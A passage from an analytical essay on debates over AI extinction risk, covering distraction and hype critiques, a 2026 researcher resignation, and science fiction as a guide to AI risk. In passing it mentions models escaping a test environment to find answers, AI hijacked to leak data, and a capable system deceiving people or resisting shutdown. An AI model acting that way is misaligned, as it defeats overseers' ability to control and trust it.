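In defense of their version, they argued that propaganda is easy to write but hard to spread, and that models capable of writing it had been freely available for a while without any prominent case of such use. They also argued that high scores on exams designed for people are weak evidence of how useful a model is at work. On security, they warned that attackers could hack an AI assistant to reveal its owner's personal data or spread a worm across the internet, and that existing models were already vulnerable.

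A pause in training new models does nothing about models already on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested instead taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and treating AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for search engines, medical tools and personal assistants. They thought the idea of a pause came from efforts to contain nuclear weapons and human cloning, which worked because those technologies were expensive. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, by contrast, could already run on a 2020 laptop.

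The point about remedies is the strongest part of their reply because it holds whatever one thinks about extinction. Even if superintelligence is dangerous, a six-month pause would not pay artists. Their ranking of the harms is less secure because it depends partly on a forecast that AI would remain much weaker than the letter implied, and events since 2023 have tested that forecast.

### Who is responsible

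The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support of its concerns. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They listed three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of the four co-authors, as saying that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

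The four blamed longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future, which they called a dangerous ideology. Their most useful addition to the distraction argument was the claim that phrases like "powerful digital minds", by suggesting that software acts on its own, encourage people to trust chatbots too much and hide the companies that made the decisions. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and those traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

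Gebru and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the pause letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, since it recommends watermarks, which they had just praised and which are a response to synthetic media. They are right that its drafters offered nothing to exploited workers or to people whose data companies had taken. Their point about blame is compatible with believing in extinction risk, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can hold its builders responsible for that too. The letter's drafters also asked for liability for the harm AI causes.

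Sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", made this argument to regulators in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments about the most significant risks. Hanna and Bender called the commitments toothless and thought they alluded to a theoretical apocalypse instead of stressing real problems. They also accused corporate laboratories of using unscientific reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

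Part of this case depends on Hanna and Bender's view of the technology. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, and denied that the models can reason. That description is much less convincing now than when they made it. The harms they list don't depend on it, since a wrongful arrest is just as wrongful when the software is capable. But they also called the future dangers a fantasy, and that claim now needs a better defence.

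### Why not attend to both?

The obvious reply to these criticisms is that a government can deal with deepfakes and the risk of extinction at the same time. Two groups of critics tried to answer that reply in 2023.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely, but disputed the phrase "global priority", because such a priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. But if the signatories thought the danger was some way off, as Lazar and colleagues took most of them to believe, harms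 that were already happening should come first.

They added that dealing with present harms tests whether we could handle future ones, and that if we won't do the hard work on the AI we have, we have little reason to trust ourselves with something stronger. They also expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to cause any given disaster well before a rogue AI could.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answer "why not both?" more directly in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Legislatures pass only so many laws a year, and researchers have only so much time. Public discussion also tends to concentrate on a few subjects, because people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. They point out that we already give low priority to some existential risks, such as an asteroid strike, because other problems are more pressing.

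The two goals sometimes conflict. Limits on publishing AI models and datasets might help prevent a rogue system, but could make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI or compete with the largest companies. Richards and colleagues accept, though, that some measures help with both goals, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They want some research on the risk of extinction to continue, and object only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

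Their ranking depends on how likely extinction is. They call it "extremely unlikely" and compare the case for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, an older argument related to the Pascal's mugging objection that Price answered. The median estimate among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, which counts against that claim. The asteroid comparison is a good one if the true figure is one in a million, but a poor one if it is roughly 5%.

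#### The argument in premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to assess. One of their sources was the 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price attacked. According to their summary, its editors complained that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

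From this and other popular articles, they reconstructed an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.

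The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Even if the talk did attract investment, some of that money could pay for work on present harms. They also doubt that executives dominate the debate, because many signatories of the extinction statement don't share the companies' interests.

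One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. The reconstruction also shows how critics mix the argument that the warnings distract with the argument that they advertise. It uses hype and investment, which belong to the advertisement argument, as a premise for the distraction argument. The distraction argument requires only that attention is limited and that discussion of extinction takes up some of it. Researchers have since tested that claim with survey experiments.

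### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the advertisement argument its best-known term, *criti-hype*, in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). The process begins when a company announces that its technology will do something astonishing. A critic believes the announcement and publishes a warning that replaces the hope with fear. Readers come away more convinced that the technology works, whether or not they agree that it is bad.

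*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that attempt impossible tasks, applies the idea to software that claims to recognise people's emotions from their faces or voices. US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That fear might lead to a ban on police using the software at protests. But employers could still use it to judge job applicants, and its makers could cite the senator's fear as evidence that it works as claimed.

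The paper calls fears about a mythical version of a technology "wishful worries" and the harm done by the real one "actual agonies". Regulation aimed at the mythical version leaves people unprotected from that harm. For example, early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, but campaigners persuaded legislators to turn to what emotion recognition was actually doing to people.

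Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls an older example from social media. When the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was said to have used Facebook to bring about Brexit and Donald Trump's victory in 2016, the journalist Joseph Bernstein argued that the alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, because advertisements that can change the result of an election can presumably also sell products.

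Vinsel's original target was critics, especially academics and journalists, who repeat companies' claims without meaning to help them. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 follow-up in which he complained that researchers who publicly deplore the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which aren't causing those harms. This brings criti-hype close to the distraction hypothesis, with the researchers as the people distracted.

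Narayanan and Kapoor applied the term to the pause letter. The letter relied on OpenAI's own paper about GPT-4 for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", so it repeated the company's boast while criticising the company. Exaggeration can also do harm directly. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready, and that people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes.

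The term "criti-hype" is only useful against claims that are inflated. There is separate evidence that claims about emotion recognition are, because psychologists have found that people do not show or perceive emotions in a uniform way. But when someone calls a warning about superintelligence criti-hype, whether the warning is inflated is still in dispute. If AI can do what the critic fears, the warning is accurate. So a reader has to find out what AI can do before deciding whether the label fits.

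### Four versions of the advertisement argument

People who say that doom sells may mean any of four things, and they need different evidence for each.

#### Deliberate marketing

The boldest claim is that companies spread fear on purpose. Techdirt quotes Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times*, who wrote that AI doomsaying was everywhere, just as OpenAI wanted. In Merchant's view, a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers.

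Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to keep asking for more research rather than dispute the findings directly. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies delay regulation in a different way, by flooding the debate with possible future risks.

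The comparison with tobacco is useful partly because it shows how much evidence a claim of deliberate strategy needs. Historians of tobacco can point to a meeting, a date and a decision. The claim that AI companies planned their warnings as marketing needs similar evidence, such as internal memos or testimony from people present at the discussions. Showing that a company gained from fear is not enough, since people often gain from things they did not plan.

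#### Sincere belief that happens to sell

A researcher may honestly think AI could kill everyone and, by saying so, make it sound like the most important product in history. This version of the argument doesn't assume bad faith, so evidence that the speaker is sincere doesn't refute it. It is also the least damaging version, because if the danger is real, a person who knows about it should speak up even if an AI company's valuation rises as a result. Whether it rises depends on how investors and customers react.

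#### Rules that keep out rivals

Companies might warn of danger to get rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't. Lazar and colleagues argued that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed regulations that would "further cement their power". They told readers to be wary of people who want both to profit from bringing fire and to be trusted as the firefighters. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that fear of misuse also gives companies an excuse to keep their models closed. OpenAI had mentioned that fear when it withheld details of GPT-4.

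Critics disagree about what the companies want. *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk weakened calls for regulation, while Lazar and colleagues thought executives were using it to ask for regulation. Both could be right, since a company might welcome rules for hypothetical future systems and oppose rules on data or wages. But if support for regulation and opposition to it count equally as signs of self-interest, nothing a company does could contradict the charge. It is better to look at who lobbied for what on each bill.

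#### Danger as the reason to build first

In the last version of the case, a company uses the risk to justify its existence, arguing that if someone is going to build a dangerous technology, it had better be a careful company like itself. Seymour writes that "The risk is the justification". He points out that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

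Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, mocks this reasoning by imagining that Ford publishes a polished report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then says it can do nothing about the problem as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. Ford's warning would drive buyers away because a burning truck hurts the person who bought it. Refusing to buy an AI product, however, does not make a customer any safer from extinction. This may be why a warning that would ruin a carmaker need not hurt an AI company, even if nobody planned it.

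The premise that rivals would carry on regardless may also be true, as *Pacing the Frontier* argued. A company can respond by asking governments to slow everyone down, or by using its rivals as a reason to keep going. Critics have the most reason to be suspicious when it does only the second.

### A resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with Coxon for Axios.

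*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a careful account of the argument in Coxon's post, which many readers took as a simple prediction of doom. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should be making this decision alone.

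Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, or about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Some retellings confuse the two periods. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade". It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

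#### How the critics responded

Seymour's essay came out eight days after the resignation, under a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said. His main explanation is the fourth version of the argument, that people who see themselves as conscientious use the danger as a reason to build AI before someone worse does.

Seymour also gives a reason to think the warnings are false, which most versions of the advertisement argument do not. He argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. Researchers may find it convenient to describe a model as if it had goals, because this predicts its behaviour in the situations they have tested. In his view, it is a mistake to treat that description as a real cause inside the machine that could produce new goals, such as survival or gathering resources. He thinks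 criti-hype exploits this mistake.

This argument is about AI, so people can test it against what AI does. It may prove less than Seymour wants. A chess program does not want to win in the way a person does, but it will still take its opponent's queen. If describing a model as having goals predicts its behaviour well, a prediction that it will resist being switched off deserves attention, whatever is going on inside the model. Seymour's better point is that predicting behaviour well in the situations tested so far does not guarantee doing so in new ones, and predictions of takeover go far beyond anything tested.

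*Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) is closer to the first version. The essay, by the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, appeared on the news site Zeteo a day after one by the AI researcher Nate Soares arguing that the threat was real. Marx combines the charges of advertisement and distraction, arguing that stories of escaping agents generate press and impress potential investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. Marx also compares the warnings to the plot of a science-fiction film and questions whether the industry is a trustworthy narrator. This criticism fits executives better than Coxon, who had just left the industry and accused it of recklessness.

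Others were blunter. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) warned that apocalypse talk misdirects both opposition and regulation.

The most careful response came a month later from Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock-market flotations worth a trillion dollars. Companies with valuations like that need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could end history makes it sound that powerful. As he put it, an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some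 work emails". He did not think this made the warnings false. The risks and rewards can both be real, and the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This is the second version, and it does not require Coxon or Hubinger to be dishonest.

Serazio's own research provides some evidence against the first version. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. When companies advertise to the general public, they present AI as helpful and ordinary, offering to organise your book club or help your child write a fan letter. If fear were a good way to sell AI to everyone, it would probably appear in these advertisements. Companies might still use fear to impress investors, who want different things from a product than households do.

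#### What the resignation cost

Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt". He told Mills in an interview that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Employees receive their shares only after six months, and he left after four, so he gave up his whole stake. Tenbarge reports a shorter stay, of about six weeks or at most a few months, but the four-month figure comes from Coxon himself.

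Giving up valuable shares is better evidence of sincerity than claiming to be sincere, and it makes deliberate marketing for Anthropic a poor explanation of what Coxon did. The evidence is imperfect because Mills also reports that Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could benefit if warnings raise the value of every leading AI company. But someone trying to raise a company's share price would be unlikely to accuse it by name of gambling with people's lives.

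Coxon's loss is not evidence about Hubinger, who kept his job. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned, but Stanciuc calls it unprompted. Even if Anthropic approved it, letting an employee speak is different from planning a campaign. The statement is also an awkward sales pitch. Saying that a product is powerful may attract investors, but admitting that there is no plan for controlling the next one gives regulators a reason to step in.

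Coxon's sacrifice also has no bearing on the other three versions, and he partly agrees with one of them. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing to superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. He told Mills that Anthropic's staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. Coxon thinks the danger is real, but his account is very close to Seymour's explanation.

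#### Taking the warning at its word

Not everyone on the left dismissed Coxon. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* used the warning to criticize the companies, asking why ruthless private firms should have so much power over humanity's future.

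That is the first half of the dilemma Lazar and colleagues had put to signatories in 2023. They had assumed most signatories thought runaway AI was a long way off. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, so for him at least the assumption no longer holds, and it is fair to ask why he doesn't call for his employer to shut down. His colleagues' usual answer is that someone less careful would take its place. Coxon had stopped accepting that answer. Critics who care mostly about corporate power can use the dilemma without deciding how likely extinction is, which gives them a stronger position than calling the warnings a stunt.

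Some critics of AI also worry that talk of hype makes critics complacent. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer include calling doomerism advertising among several habits they consider dangerously inadequate for understanding what is going on. They point to officials revoking visas because of what AI tools flagged, and to an AI jobs crisis. An employer can replace staff with software whether or not the software's makers exaggerate, and the better the software works, the more staff it may replace. A critic who insists that AI barely works will struggle to explain why so many people could lose their jobs to it.

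### Motive and truth

People who profit from a warning can still be right, as locksmiths can be about burglary. A profit motive is a reason for readers to check a warning about AI, but to show that the warning is false, a critic needs evidence or reasoning about AI itself, which Seymour tried to provide with his argument about goals.

A speaker's motive matters less when readers can check the claim. Dawn Song's job at Meta hardly affects the value of the software tests she cited in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. Hubinger's 10%, however, is a personal estimate. Anyone who relies on it relies on his judgement, so his position at Anthropic is a good reason to give it less weight. Giving it less weight does not make the probability zero, but it does mean looking for estimates from people with less at stake, and these are not easy to find. Gebru and colleagues argue that even academics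 in the field depend largely on Silicon Valley for money.

The same scepticism should apply to people who play the danger down. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay calling extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, whom Swoboda and colleagues list among those who said that current problems deserve our full attention, was Meta's president of global affairs at the time. A company that builds AI clearly stands to gain if people believe that catastrophic risks don't require strict regulation. But a financial interest can't be enough to refute a claim, because it would then refute both the claim that AI poses a serious risk of extinction and the claim that it doesn't, and one of those has to be true.

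## Arguments about science fiction as a guide to AI risk

Seymour's essay on the Anthropic resignation ran under a picture from *Terminator 2*, and Marx compared the warnings to a film plot. Articles about the Future of Life Institute had used the same imagery years earlier. Emilia Javorsky, who works there, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". People who fear AI dislike these pictures about as much as people who think the fear is silly do, so the argument over fiction does not follow the usual split between the two camps.

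### The stories and the technical worry

Most researchers who worry about losing control of AI fear a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Developers train a system by rewarding certain results, and the goal it ends up with may not be the one they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. A capable enough system might therefore deceive or resist people without hating them or having any feelings at all.

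The familiar stories are far older than the technical worry about AI. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins with Homer's golden handmaidens and with Talos, a bronze giant who threw boulders at invaders of Crete. The most lasting plot is the rebellion of a created being. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist abandons the creature he has made, and it takes revenge. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", and its robots destroy their makers. Cave and Dihal think the plot survives because people want servants who are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", and suspect that such servants would not accept that status. The created beings in these rebellion stories have a grievance, but the system in the technical worry has none, and treating it better would not make it safe.

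Another stock character is the computer that refuses an order. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew and will not let an astronaut back on board. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) thought HAL had ranked the mission above the crew's lives, which is "an error of specification from a software standpoint". That is very close to the technical worry about AI. But HAL's personality misleads audiences, because its calm voice and later pleas for its life make it easy to take for a villain.

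The robot army is a much less accurate picture of the risk. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with humanoid robots. The technical concern about AI doesn't depend on self-awareness. A system far more capable than people would also have little reason to build humanoid robots or start a war it could lose.

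Another of Chubb's interviewees suggested testing such plots by replacing the word "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story still makes sense. It does if the software puts a mission ahead of a crew, but not if the software loathes humanity.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, gives several reasons, all unrelated to how AI behaves, why the less realistic plots are so common. Films need characters with bodies, and the easiest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. Conflict holds an audience's attention better than a perfect world does. Studios pay for films that resemble earlier hits, and journalists in a hurry pick from a small stock of images.

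Readers also help select which imagined futures become popular. The novelist Cory Doctorow, in *Why We're Still Talking About Terminator and the Matrix* (2015), compares the process to a Ouija board. Writers imagine a huge range of futures, and the ones that match the public's hopes and anxieties catch on. Doctorow thought runaway AI was popular because people were worried about inequality. If so, the success of *The Terminator* is evidence of what its audience worried about.

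### Frightened of the wrong thing

In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (Issues in Science and Technology), Ed Finn, who founded a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argues that a few old nightmares about killer robots and godlike machines still dominate how people picture AI. He allows that those threats may be coming, but thinks the public has "lost sight of the road immediately ahead", where software already sifts job applications, assesses loans and influences medical decisions.

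The Royal Society workshops, which Cave and Dihal's research project helped organise, came to a similar view. According to their report, false fears can draw attention away from biased decisions and lost privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. They can also lead governments to regulate things that don't need it, or put people off useful technology. False hopes also do damage, because investors and the public lose confidence when a promised machine fails to appear.

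Fiction can also give people false reassurance. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics are rules built into his fictional robots that forbid them to harm people. Dihal notes in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a 100-page US Navy report referred to the laws, which she found "slightly terrifying". The laws are a storytelling device, and many of Asimov's plots depend on them failing.

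In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics, and asked which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. *The Terminator* came up most often, followed by HAL. The interviewees thought that most stories showed AI either solving everything or destroying everyone, and they blamed the media, science-fiction writers and technology companies, all of which gain from attention. One wondered how people would see AI if their first AI story had been *WALL-E*, a film about a gentle robot that clears up rubbish.

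They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI. It was already doing useful work in factories, farms and postal sorting, where storytellers and most of the public never go. One of them said, "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories". They also wanted more stories about bias and about people who have no say in how companies build AI. Chubb and colleagues suggest asking who is telling an AI story, what genre it belongs to and what it is for.

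These interviews are better evidence of what the experts disliked than of what the public believes. Chubb and colleagues say that they studied what a group of specialists thought of the stories, not the stories themselves, and their questions assumed that some stories were missing. Nearly all the interviewees also thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction. One called human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction than anything we can realistically expect". Many computer scientists would have agreed in 2020, but that judgement looks poor now. Back then, the recent escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment would have sounded like a film plot, although the models were only looking for test answers.

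The complaint about boring stories holds up better, since a biased loan decision does harm however capable AI becomes.

### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, believes that AI will probably kill everyone, but he also wrote one of the most thorough attacks on *The Terminator* as a guide to AI. He had been warning about superintelligence for years, and found that more than half the time people answered by mentioning a film. According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he named the mistake of generalizing from fiction in a 2003 talk. He made the full argument in an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007).

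Yudkowsky first points out that novelists, unlike forecasters, have to entertain. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That may be much more likely than a war in which humans beat the robots, but it would be no fun to watch.

Yudkowsky thinks that ignoring the heroics would not be enough to correct for this, because a story cannot express uncertainty. He illustrates the problem with an unreadable scene in which the hero boards an alien ship with a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% probability of carrying an iron crowbar and a 45% probability of carrying a black discus. Characters can be ignorant, but their author has to decide what happens, down to the colour of somebody's earrings. People then refer to all those decisions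 by a short label, such as "*The Matrix*", and talk about them as if they were one idea.

One bit of evidence is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, only four are left. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few possibilities that deserve serious thought, and very little to choose among them. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us all in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one scenario without the evidence needed to justify considering it. Even the answer "no" is not much use, because it leaves an enormous number of other futures unexamined.

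The film then shapes the discussion. Robot armies suggest an "us against them" struggle, so people ask who would win instead of how many kinds of mind an AI might have, or how much depends on the way developers build the first AIs. Journalists would ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, because both questions leave out most of the possible answers.

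Yudkowsky claims that people who know *The Terminator* is fiction still use it as if it were a historical case from elsewhere. When asked to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He admits to having done the same thing himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants would not add much intelligence, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries as if they were real.

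Yudkowsky cites experiments in which glimpsing a single word changed people's estimates, and asks how much worse a two-hour film must be. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing many findings of that kind, and how much a film changes anyone's mind would have to be tested by experiment. His point about the 98 bits is stronger because it does not depend on psychology. Starting from *The Matrix* would be a mistake even if films had no influence on us.

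Finn thinks the image of killer robots distracts the public from the loan software, and Yudkowsky thinks the distraction is from a superintelligence that wins without a fight. Replacing the Terminator with a more accurate picture of AI could therefore make the public more or less worried about extinction, depending on which of them is right about AI.

### What stories are good for

Finn also strongly defends fiction. He thinks its job is to explore, and he admits that for every lucky prediction, such as Jules Verne's submarine, there are "a zillion misses". He thinks a good story makes its author answer questions that an inventor can leave vague, such as who owns the machine, who repairs it, and what happens if you drop toast in it. He repeats an old saying among science-fiction writers that the genre should imagine the traffic jam as well as the car.

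He gives an example of this working. His centre commissions stories and asks specialists to respond to them. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, wrote that one by Paolo Bacigalupi had shown him a connection in robotics law that he had never noticed. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because Calo could check the idea against the law instead of relying on the story as evidence.

Stories can also help people imagine things they otherwise couldn't. Finn once helped to run a workshop for nuclear weapons experts, who found it almost impossible to picture a world without such weapons. People struggle to plan for an outcome they cannot picture, whether they hope for it or dread it. According to the Royal Society report, some workshop participants also thought fears about nuclear power had been partly helpful, because they led the people developing it to make safety part of their culture.

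Another defence is that stories give people who disagree a common language. Much of the evidence on this comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of their events. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had already described the campaign for general readers in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

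Campaigners against autonomous weapons at first wanted nothing to do with films. When a group of worried scientists asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused, partly because they feared looking as if they had fallen for science fiction. By April 2013, reporters had been comparing the weapons to Terminators for six years, so when the campaigners launched a campaign that month, they called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, said they had learned from Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*, to turn an insult into armour. He thought it best to mention science fiction once and then move on to the real world.

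The campaigners against autonomous weapons moved on from science fiction. In their first press release, they said they were not talking about the Terminator. In reports for governments, they wrote about "fully autonomous weapons" and whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in a speech. The speakers who brought up science fiction supported the weapons and used it to portray their opponents as hysterical. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the technology.

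The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* describes research in which the Terminator image got people engaged with policy on killer robots and seemed to keep them focused on real issues. Carpenter's account supports a weaker claim. Two words from popular culture told everyone what the subject was, after which the campaigners worked hard to get away from the films. (Fiction about killer robots had no significant effect on what the general population thought of the weapons, according to an experiment described in Good Authority, though it had a strong one on science-fiction fans.)

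Science-fiction framing may work better for weapons than for extinction risk. An autonomous weapon is a machine built to kill people, so "killer robot" is a fair description, even if the weapon looks more like a small drone than the Terminator. The term would be misleading for a system that nobody designed as a weapon but that does harm while pursuing some other goal.

### "That's just science fiction"

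The supporters of autonomous weapons in Geneva used fiction in a way that is now common in arguments about AI. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided people concerned with AI safety into those with addressable worries about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* calls Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world's resources doing so, "very early science fiction", straight out of Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The comparison is a good one. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, so it keeps following an instruction he no longer wants followed. The article misses this point when it claims that Bostrom expects intelligent machines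 to be hostile, since neither the broom nor the paperclip machine is.

Even a perfect resemblance to science fiction would not show that Bostrom is wrong. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Studios would have made films about robot uprisings whether or not AI was dangerous, for the reasons the Royal Society gives, so the films are not evidence either way. Fiction described submarines before they were in general use, but it also described warp drives, which nobody has built.

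It is reasonable to guess at first that a claim that sounds like science fiction is probably false, because most of what happens in science fiction never happens in life. But most detailed predictions fail wherever they come from, usually because of the detail. Once there is direct evidence about AI, such as how models behave in tests, a first guess based on genre should not count for much.

Green's joke contains a different argument, that people who worry about AI got their fears from films. If that is true of someone, it is a good reason to ignore their gut feelings, but it doesn't refute any reasons they give, any more than a profit motive would.

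Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* is a better model for sceptics because, despite its title, it gives a reason that concerns AI. It argues that animals evolved an instinct to survive, and with it an urge to dominate others, but that AI did not evolve and so has no such instinct. This is convincing against Skynet, but less so against the technical worry that a system would resist being switched off only because it could not otherwise finish its task. Researchers can at least investigate this disagreement by observing how trained systems behave.

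### Writing scenarios on purpose

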